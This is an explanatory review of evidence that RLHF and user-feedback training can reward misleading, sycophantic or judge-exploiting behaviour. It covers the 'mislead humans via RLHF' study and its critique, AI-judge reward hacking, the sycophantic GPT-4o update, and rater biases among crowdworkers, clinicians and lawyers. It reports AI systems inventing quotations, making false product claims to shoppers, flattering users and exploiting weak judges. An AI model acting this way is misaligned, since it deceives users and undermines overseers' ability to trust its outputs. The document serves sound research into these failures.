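Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally set out to build on the study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reproduced the original training on the stories with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time, regardless of the quality of its arguments.

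The models had not learned to do better because neither the policy nor the reward models saw the full story. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could not check whether a quotation was real.

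Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table does leave the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could hardly have learned from the table what was missing.

### Training again with the full story

To test whether the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 could not take inputs that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering, instead of answering first and then justifying its choice. This time accuracy rose to about 70% as the reward increased.

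The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers reported a starting accuracy of 49% in one place and 36% in another. Early in training, the policy sometimes ran out of space before stating an answer, so some of the gain from 36% may have come from learning to finish in time. Even so, 70% is far above both the 50% expected from guessing and the roughly 50% that the original models reached.

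Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the new prompts told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct. They also described a system that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story word for word, which would make invented quotations less effective. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the longer text alone.

A further run kept the new model and prompts but gave the policy shortened stories again and gave the reward model no stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the full text. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The new model or the new prompts must have removed it, and the researchers did not test these separately. This result therefore does not support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

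This run also leaves open whether the arguments became more misleading. Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, does not require accuracy to fall. If the reward rose in this run while accuracy stayed flat, people might still have found the later arguments more convincing. Chandna and colleagues could not check this because they had no human evaluators. They also retrained only one of the three set-ups, partly because each run took eight large processors about three days.

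The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code truncated about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues thought this could explain part of the effect but would have been somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. However, the researchers wrote the rule that rewarded programs, so this part of the study shows how a policy can exploit limited checking, not what a reward model learns from human comparisons.

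### The original authors' reply

The version of the critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters who don't have time to check a long source. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended because they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They defend shortening the stories by saying that popular training software often cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs.

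The comparison with real raters is partly reasonable. A rater with three minutes can't read a long report and may have to judge a summary of it by how plausible the summary sounds. But the study's own evaluators had the story and could search it for a quotation, while the reward model had no access to it. Time pressure on raters also doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy. It was hidden to reduce computation, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would try to avoid hiding it. The paper also calls its method "a standard RLHF pipeline", which is hard to reconcile with deliberately withholding the source from the reward model.

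The story experiment is therefore good evidence of what RLHF can do when the reward can't depend on correctness. The 24-point rise in accepted errors doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary RLHF, where the policy usually receives the whole prompt and raters can catch at least some mistakes. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising human feedback risks rewarding misleading answers, but they object to using this experiment to measure that risk.

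### What a reward can teach when information is missing

Suppose people who have read a story write arguments about it, and their arguments are right 70% of the time when they cite evidence and 40% of the time when they don't. A reward model that doesn't have the story can do no better than score the two kinds of argument 0.7 and 0.4. A policy that doesn't have the story either can only guess the answer, but it can score 0.7 every time by citing evidence, invented if necessary. The scores are accurate for arguments by people who have read the story, but not for those of a policy that cites evidence without having read it.

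A policy that has the story could answer correctly, but this would increase its reward only if correct answers led to better-looking arguments. An invented quotation that looks as good as a real one gets the same reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically for raters who see only part of what a model does. One failure it defines is "deceptive inflation", in which the policy makes its work look better than it is.

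In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which only the rater lacked information. Their chatbot advised shoppers and had a full table of product features that the shoppers could not see. A larger language model played the shopper and rated the service, either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met its needs. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the shopper's actual benefit. In one example, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed.

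The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. They scored each person's benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, with lower prices scoring higher.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
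| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This experiment is stronger evidence than the story experiment that raters' lack of information is enough to cause harm, because the chatbot had the facts it needed to be honest. But the ratings used for training came from an AI model, and real shoppers can often check a product's specifications elsewhere.

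### Later tests with AI judges

More recent experiments have tested for the same pattern with AI judges instead of people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small Qwen models answer school mathematics problems with little room for reasoning, judge their own answers, and train on the verdicts. In the main test, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded exact correctness instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

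These problems included all the information the judge needed to work out the answers. When Zhou told it to solve each problem and compare its result with the answer shown, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one shown, it accepted only 1%. Evidently, the answer shown can sway a judge even when no information is missing.

Zhou also points out that the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. The gap can reach 50 percentage points for a model that is right half the time, like the one in the story experiment, but only 5 for a model that is right 95% of the time. Stronger models should therefore show the problem mainly on tasks they still often get wrong.

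Flat accuracy alone doesn't prove that a reward is at fault. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against a range of AI judges and found that acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Rewarding correct answers improved the larger model by 5.4 points but did not detectably improve the smaller one, which apparently could not learn much in such a short training run under any reward. Wen and colleagues' control with a correctness reward was therefore important.

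The most realistic of these tests paired a capable model with a weaker judge on complete problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy rose from below 67% to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on verified answers reached an accuracy of 77.3%. Training with an imperfect judge can therefore improve a model before the model learns to exploit the judge. Developers without an answer key would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

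## Votes from users: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of the judgements described so far came from hired raters, or from language models used in their place. Companies also learn from people who use chatbots for their own purposes, through votes, thumbs-up buttons and emoji reactions. The best-known source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that later became LMArena and, in early 2026, Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

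Unlike paid raters, who often judge answers to somebody else's request, users have written the prompt and know what the answer is for. But they get no training, and nobody checks their votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Voters receive no pay, rankings or badges, and the researchers take this as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous use. The voters may still be unrepresentative, since almost a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education, perhaps because many schools and universities use the site.

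Users and paid raters also seem to respond differently to agreement when more is at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena votes, this gap rose from 7.8 percentage points when the user's claim had low stakes to 16.3 when the stakes were high. Among the crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The crowdworkers were playing the part of users, so they may have found it easier to accept a correction. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, which could explain some of the contrast.

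### Adjusting the ranking for style

In August 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked level with or above several much stronger models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group then running the site, tested how much of such a result came from length and formatting. The researchers added four terms to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

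Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each difference is first calculated as (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount), so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The researchers then rescaled the differences to make the coefficients comparable.

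| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of votes, while an answer with one more unit of lists would win less than 51%. The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when the regression left out length, so lists seemed appealing mostly because they appeared in longer answers.

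The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A version of GPT-4o stayed first. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie it for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

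This adjustment, like the length adjustment for summaries, can remove credit for useful content. In LMSYS's example, a worked explanation of a reasoning problem may make an answer both longer and better.

Refusals create a similar difficulty. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article from the time, GPT-4o-mini won votes with its style of lists and line breaks, but Claude also lost some by refusing too many requests. Refusals tend to be short, so if users vote against them, some of that dislike will appear in the regression as a preference for length. The adjustment will then raise the scores of models that refuse often, even though the users who voted against an unhelpful refusal may have been right.

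### Tone and later corrections

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and the number of emojis to a regression that already included length and formatting. A Gemini model sorted the answers into five categories of tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". Emojis had almost no effect once the regression included the other features.

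The win rates for tone are not adjusted for other factors, including accuracy. In the published example of a negative tone, the chatbot scolds the user for including a needless detail in a puzzle about sisters, then gets the puzzle wrong. The "very negative" example is a blunt but correct statement that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Users who voted against negative responses could therefore have been objecting to mistakes or unwelcome corrections rather than to tone.

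Arena still uses this regression method and now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the style adjustment. It also gives each model a range of plausible ranks alongside its position.

In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The second bias may arise because people are familiar with that company's style, or because its models continue the conversation more smoothly. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias before counting the votes from May onwards.

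Since June, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures depend less on how an answer reads, although users may still download a good-looking file before checking it.

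### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a model from Meta reached second place on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different version. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena also published the results of more than 2,000 of the comparisons.

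Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta described this version in small print as "optimized for conversationality". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of variants.

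When LMArena tested the released version of Maverick, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post that put it in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the released version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

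The experimental version probably got some of its votes because of its style, since its rank fell when LMArena adjusted for formatting and tone. But neither company said in its statement how the versions' training differed, so the released model may also have given worse answers. A difference of 30 places doesn't show how often users would prefer one version to the other, because many models can have similar scores.

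Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, closes part of this gap. A developer who wants a score published before a model's release must now confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and receive the results privately. Choosing the winner is a form of best-of-N sampling in which the candidates are models instead of answers, and users' votes replace the reward model's scores.

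If a developer tests ten equally good variants, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best score will be about 12 points too high on average. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release. These new votes remove the advantage due to luck, but not any advantage that comes from a style voters like.

### When the answer agrees with the user

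Agreement is harder to adjust for than length, because the same sentence agrees with one user and contradicts another. The most influential early evidence that people reward it comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They took 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset and asked GPT-4 which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, more concise and so on, for 23 features in all. They then fitted

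P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where σ is the logistic function. Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The α values measure how strongly each feature predicts the raters' choices. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on comparisons it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

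No single feature shifted an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of winning in every version of the analysis, though sounding authoritative was stronger in some. More truthful answers were also more likely to win.

Agreement's high ranking needs careful interpretation. Sharma and colleagues combined two features, agreement with what the user said and with what the user implied, because they were too closely related to separate reliably, whereas authoritativeness had only one feature. GPT-4 also recorded whether an answer matched the user's beliefs but did not record whether those beliefs were true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that raters in this dataset often preferred agreement when the user was right.

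The definition of authoritativeness also covers more than a confident tone. GPT-4's instructions described forceful writing that "may not adequately express nuance". Raters still preferred authoritative writing after the regression controlled for truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4. This is better evidence that raters favor confidence than a simple correlation between tone and quality scores.

### Convincing agreement against correction

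In a second experiment, about users who were wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches of any US state. They sorted these into eight levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer with arguments for the misconception.

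Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement itself, because a bare correction offers no detail. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but not entirely fair, because the sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive. The researchers had used another reward model to choose each one from 4,096 attempts.

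Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up, and the misconceptions were attributed to someone else, so the experiment measured how well outsiders resist a persuasive falsehood. A user who already believes it might resist less. Some of the hardest items, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, may not be misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the statements may be true.

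Even an imperfect reward model can reduce sycophancy. The researchers told a model to write sycophantic answers, then used Claude 2's reward model to choose among 4,096 of them. This made the chosen answers more truthful on average. For the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with 25% under an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one.

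Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model more often tailored feedback to what the user liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic when that training began. This is consistent with a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and disfavours it on others.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

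OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training. OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

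Adding a new reward signal can reverse which answer training favors, even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose the existing rewards put a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal puts the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still leads by 0.25 points. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and with a β of 10, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer relative to the candid one by about 7.

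OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. It calls this an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part".

OpenAI could state from its own records that it had added the signal, what its tests had shown and why it went ahead, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. It published neither the weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The two accounts also leave some doubt about how new the signal was. In the first, OpenAI says it was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models, so the April change may have been only in how it used this feedback.

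### Why the tests did not stop the release

The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others the old one, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

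The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. One of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had just become a training signal. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their feedback should also score well on that feedback in a test. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they judged the model against OpenAI's intended behaviour rather than by whether they liked a particular reply.

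Users may not notice sycophancy at all, and those who don't cannot use a thumbs-down to warn a developer about it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used both a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one for problem-solving tasks. When asked afterwards whether the chatbots differed, only seven described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Participants rated both chatbots highly for helpfulness and reliability.

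OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

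The company said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that there was no evidence of a broad effect. Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues strengthens the case for a broad effect. When they put a short profile of the user directly before a question, all 14 models they tested inappropriately agreed more often, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and closely matched the questions, so ordinary memories may have less effect.

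### Training on users' reactions

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight of the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

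| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%.

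The most visible trick was saying goodbye, since people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. But if the extra goodbyes also received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28-point gain.

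Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. Replies contained more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed, so the familiar preference for longer answers does not explain the result. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

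The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on the choices of expert annotators. Its fall shows that, at least at the higher weight, training for users' reactions conflicted with annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues say that the 28% gain came while maintaining helpfulness, but that description fits the version with the smaller gain much better. The experiment shows that training on users' reactions can make a model more cheerful and less helpful. It does not show that such training makes a model sycophantic, because they did not test whether the model agreed with false claims more often.

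Rewarding long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, could discourage some of these habits. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, training on delayed ratings served shoppers much better than training on immediate ones. But a shopper finds out whether a television has the promised resolution, while someone who receives flattering advice may never learn what better advice would have been. Han and colleagues also found that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, were much harder to predict from individual replies. And users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still use the chatbot a week or two later, so rewarding return visits might produce a similarly cheerful chatbot.

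## What changes when the raters are experts

Crowdworkers and chatbot users often judge answers on subjects they don't know well. An expert can recognise many errors without looking anything up, so should have less need to judge by tone or length. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined whether experts prefer safer answers. They used data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models.

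The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for answers that could mislead or endanger someone. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

### Choices and safety scores from the same clinicians

For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had both a clinician's choice between two answers and the same clinician's scores for each. The chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on accuracy in 39.0% of these comparisons and on harmlessness in 46.0%. In 19.8%, it scored no higher on any of the safety criteria.

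Most of these votes were ties on the criterion in question, as becomes clear once the votes for a lower-scoring answer are separated out:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

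When the accuracy scores differed, clinicians chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. When the harmlessness scores differed, they chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time. So there is little sign in these votes that clinicians knowingly prefer unsafe answers. Where the scores were equal, the choice may have been a matter of taste.

The ties still affect training, because a reward model learns from every vote, including the fifth or so in which the chosen answer was no better on any safety criterion. Something else must have decided those votes. If it was often length, the model will learn to reward length, even if no clinician would put length ahead of a patient's safety.

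The close match between the clinicians' choices and scores may also make their judgment look better than it was. A clinician who overlooks a wrong dose in a well-written answer will probably both choose the answer and score it as accurate, and nobody checked the scores independently. Liking an answer overall could also raise all its scores, as seems to have happened with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. The clinicians agreed with one another less about accuracy than about qualities such as fairness and confidence.

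### What counts as a surface feature

Elhassan and colleagues next tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. They measured this with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than tossing a coin and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing, or referring the user elsewhere | 0.0002 |
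| All of these | 0.731 |

The researchers conclude that length, clarity and completeness, which they call "surface" features, outweigh safety. The gap is small, since pseudo-R² values of 0.551 and 0.588 correspond to typical probabilities of about 73% and 75% for the clinician's actual choice. The surface group also had three features, while the safety group had only two.

The bigger problem is the label "surface features". It covers clarity and completeness, which the clinicians scored themselves, and an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe. The surface features and the safety scores evidently overlap a great deal, because their separate pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139 while the full model reaches only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises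 it by 0.14. The remaining 0.41 could be attributed to either group. Of the three surface features, only length can be measured without judging the content, and the researchers don't report how much it contributed by itself.

Their comparison of whole models is even weaker, because the models did not answer the same cases. Some had to interpret electrocardiograms, a task on which 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, while others received only text. The published figures also conflict. One chart shows a correlation of −0.61 between models' popularity and their rate of harmlessness failures, but the correlation calculated from the scores listed for 12 of the models is about −0.06.

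The researchers' main example compares the most popular model, GPT-OSS 120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, with the "more conservative" Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed in 7.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most popular model. The analysis of individual votes is better evidence because both answers in a pair respond to the same case.

### Experts in a hurry and experts with training

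Clinicians may know enough to catch an error but not read far enough to find it. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians on answers to their own questions, using a site like Chatbot Arena that only clinicians could use. The median comparison took 55 seconds. The median length was 4,386 characters for chosen answers and 3,804 for rejected ones, or roughly 1,400 words together. Reading that much takes between five and six minutes, and only about one comparison in ten lasted that long.

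Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Accuracy may have come up less often partly because both answers were often accurate, as with the MOOVE votes. Answers with more bold text won more often, while those with more lists won less often. Length had no clear effect once the regression included formatting, but the estimate was so uncertain that the effect could have been as large as in Chatbot Arena.

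*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from 102 researchers who compared answers about the scientific literature. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. A second expert in a closely related field made the same choice in 82% of the cases checked. The coefficient for length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, but SciArena also removed most formatting, which could have changed how voters responded to length.

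Expertise helped most clearly in how raters treated citations. On Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being preferred about as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). On SciArena, supporting citations raised those chances (0.155), but irrelevant or contradictory ones lowered them (−0.154). The researchers rating answers there apparently considered whether the references were any good, not just whether they were present. An AI model classified the citations, so the exact values are less certain than the difference between the sites.

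### Lawyers, rubrics and length

Experts could also score answers against a written list of criteria instead of comparing them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 lawyers on 30 legal tasks, such as outlining a reply brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers for each task, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. Each lawyer compared the three answers in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored each answer using a rubric written by legal experts.

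In direct comparisons, lawyers picked the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores were higher for that answer in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. Scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.73 minutes per answer against 1.92 minutes per comparison. However, the answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers' choices may partly reflect a preference for length.

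To see how much length mattered, the researchers rewrote the weaker answer in some pairs to be longer than the excellent answer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs after judging the originals. They preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs and 43.7% of the new ones.

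Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3 points above chance (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%). The researchers caution that this is not necessarily a bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more of what a client needs, and rewriting an answer to a word count may change its quality in other ways.

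Even so, the result weakens the case against rubrics. With length balanced, the same equations imply that lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so the comparison is rough. Length can also raise rubric scores, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. These particular rubrics were also coarse, giving the same points to answers from different quality levels in about three quarters of criterion-level comparisons.

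Lawyers with four to seven years in practice picked the answer meant to be better 74% of the time, while the group with 20 years or more, only seven lawyers, did so 56% of the time. Since that answer was nearly always the longer one, the senior lawyers may have been worse at seeing the intended differences or less swayed by length.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

A reward model learns little from a rater who would choose differently next week. In *SciArena*, researchers judged some pairs again after at least two weeks and made the same choice 94% of the time.

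Ordinary users were much less stable in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants recruited through Prolific compared answers to their own past queries. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If there were only two options, a person with an 80% chance of making their usual choice each time would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

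The contrast with the scientists can't be attributed to expertise alone. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a disagreement. The tasks also differ, since a user's mood may affect whether a personal touch is welcome but does not affect whether a paper supports a claim.

Random changes of mind mostly cancel out over many comparisons, unlike a shared bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that inconsistency does not always cancel out. They reanalysed data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

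That percentage is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add the two tests. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, on which dropping any half of the raters would change some verdicts.

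The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme ranged from nearly harmless to dangerous, so a rater who condemned everything that mentioned self-harm would look more consistent than one who weighed each request separately. This could also explain why the raters measured as consistent were harsher.

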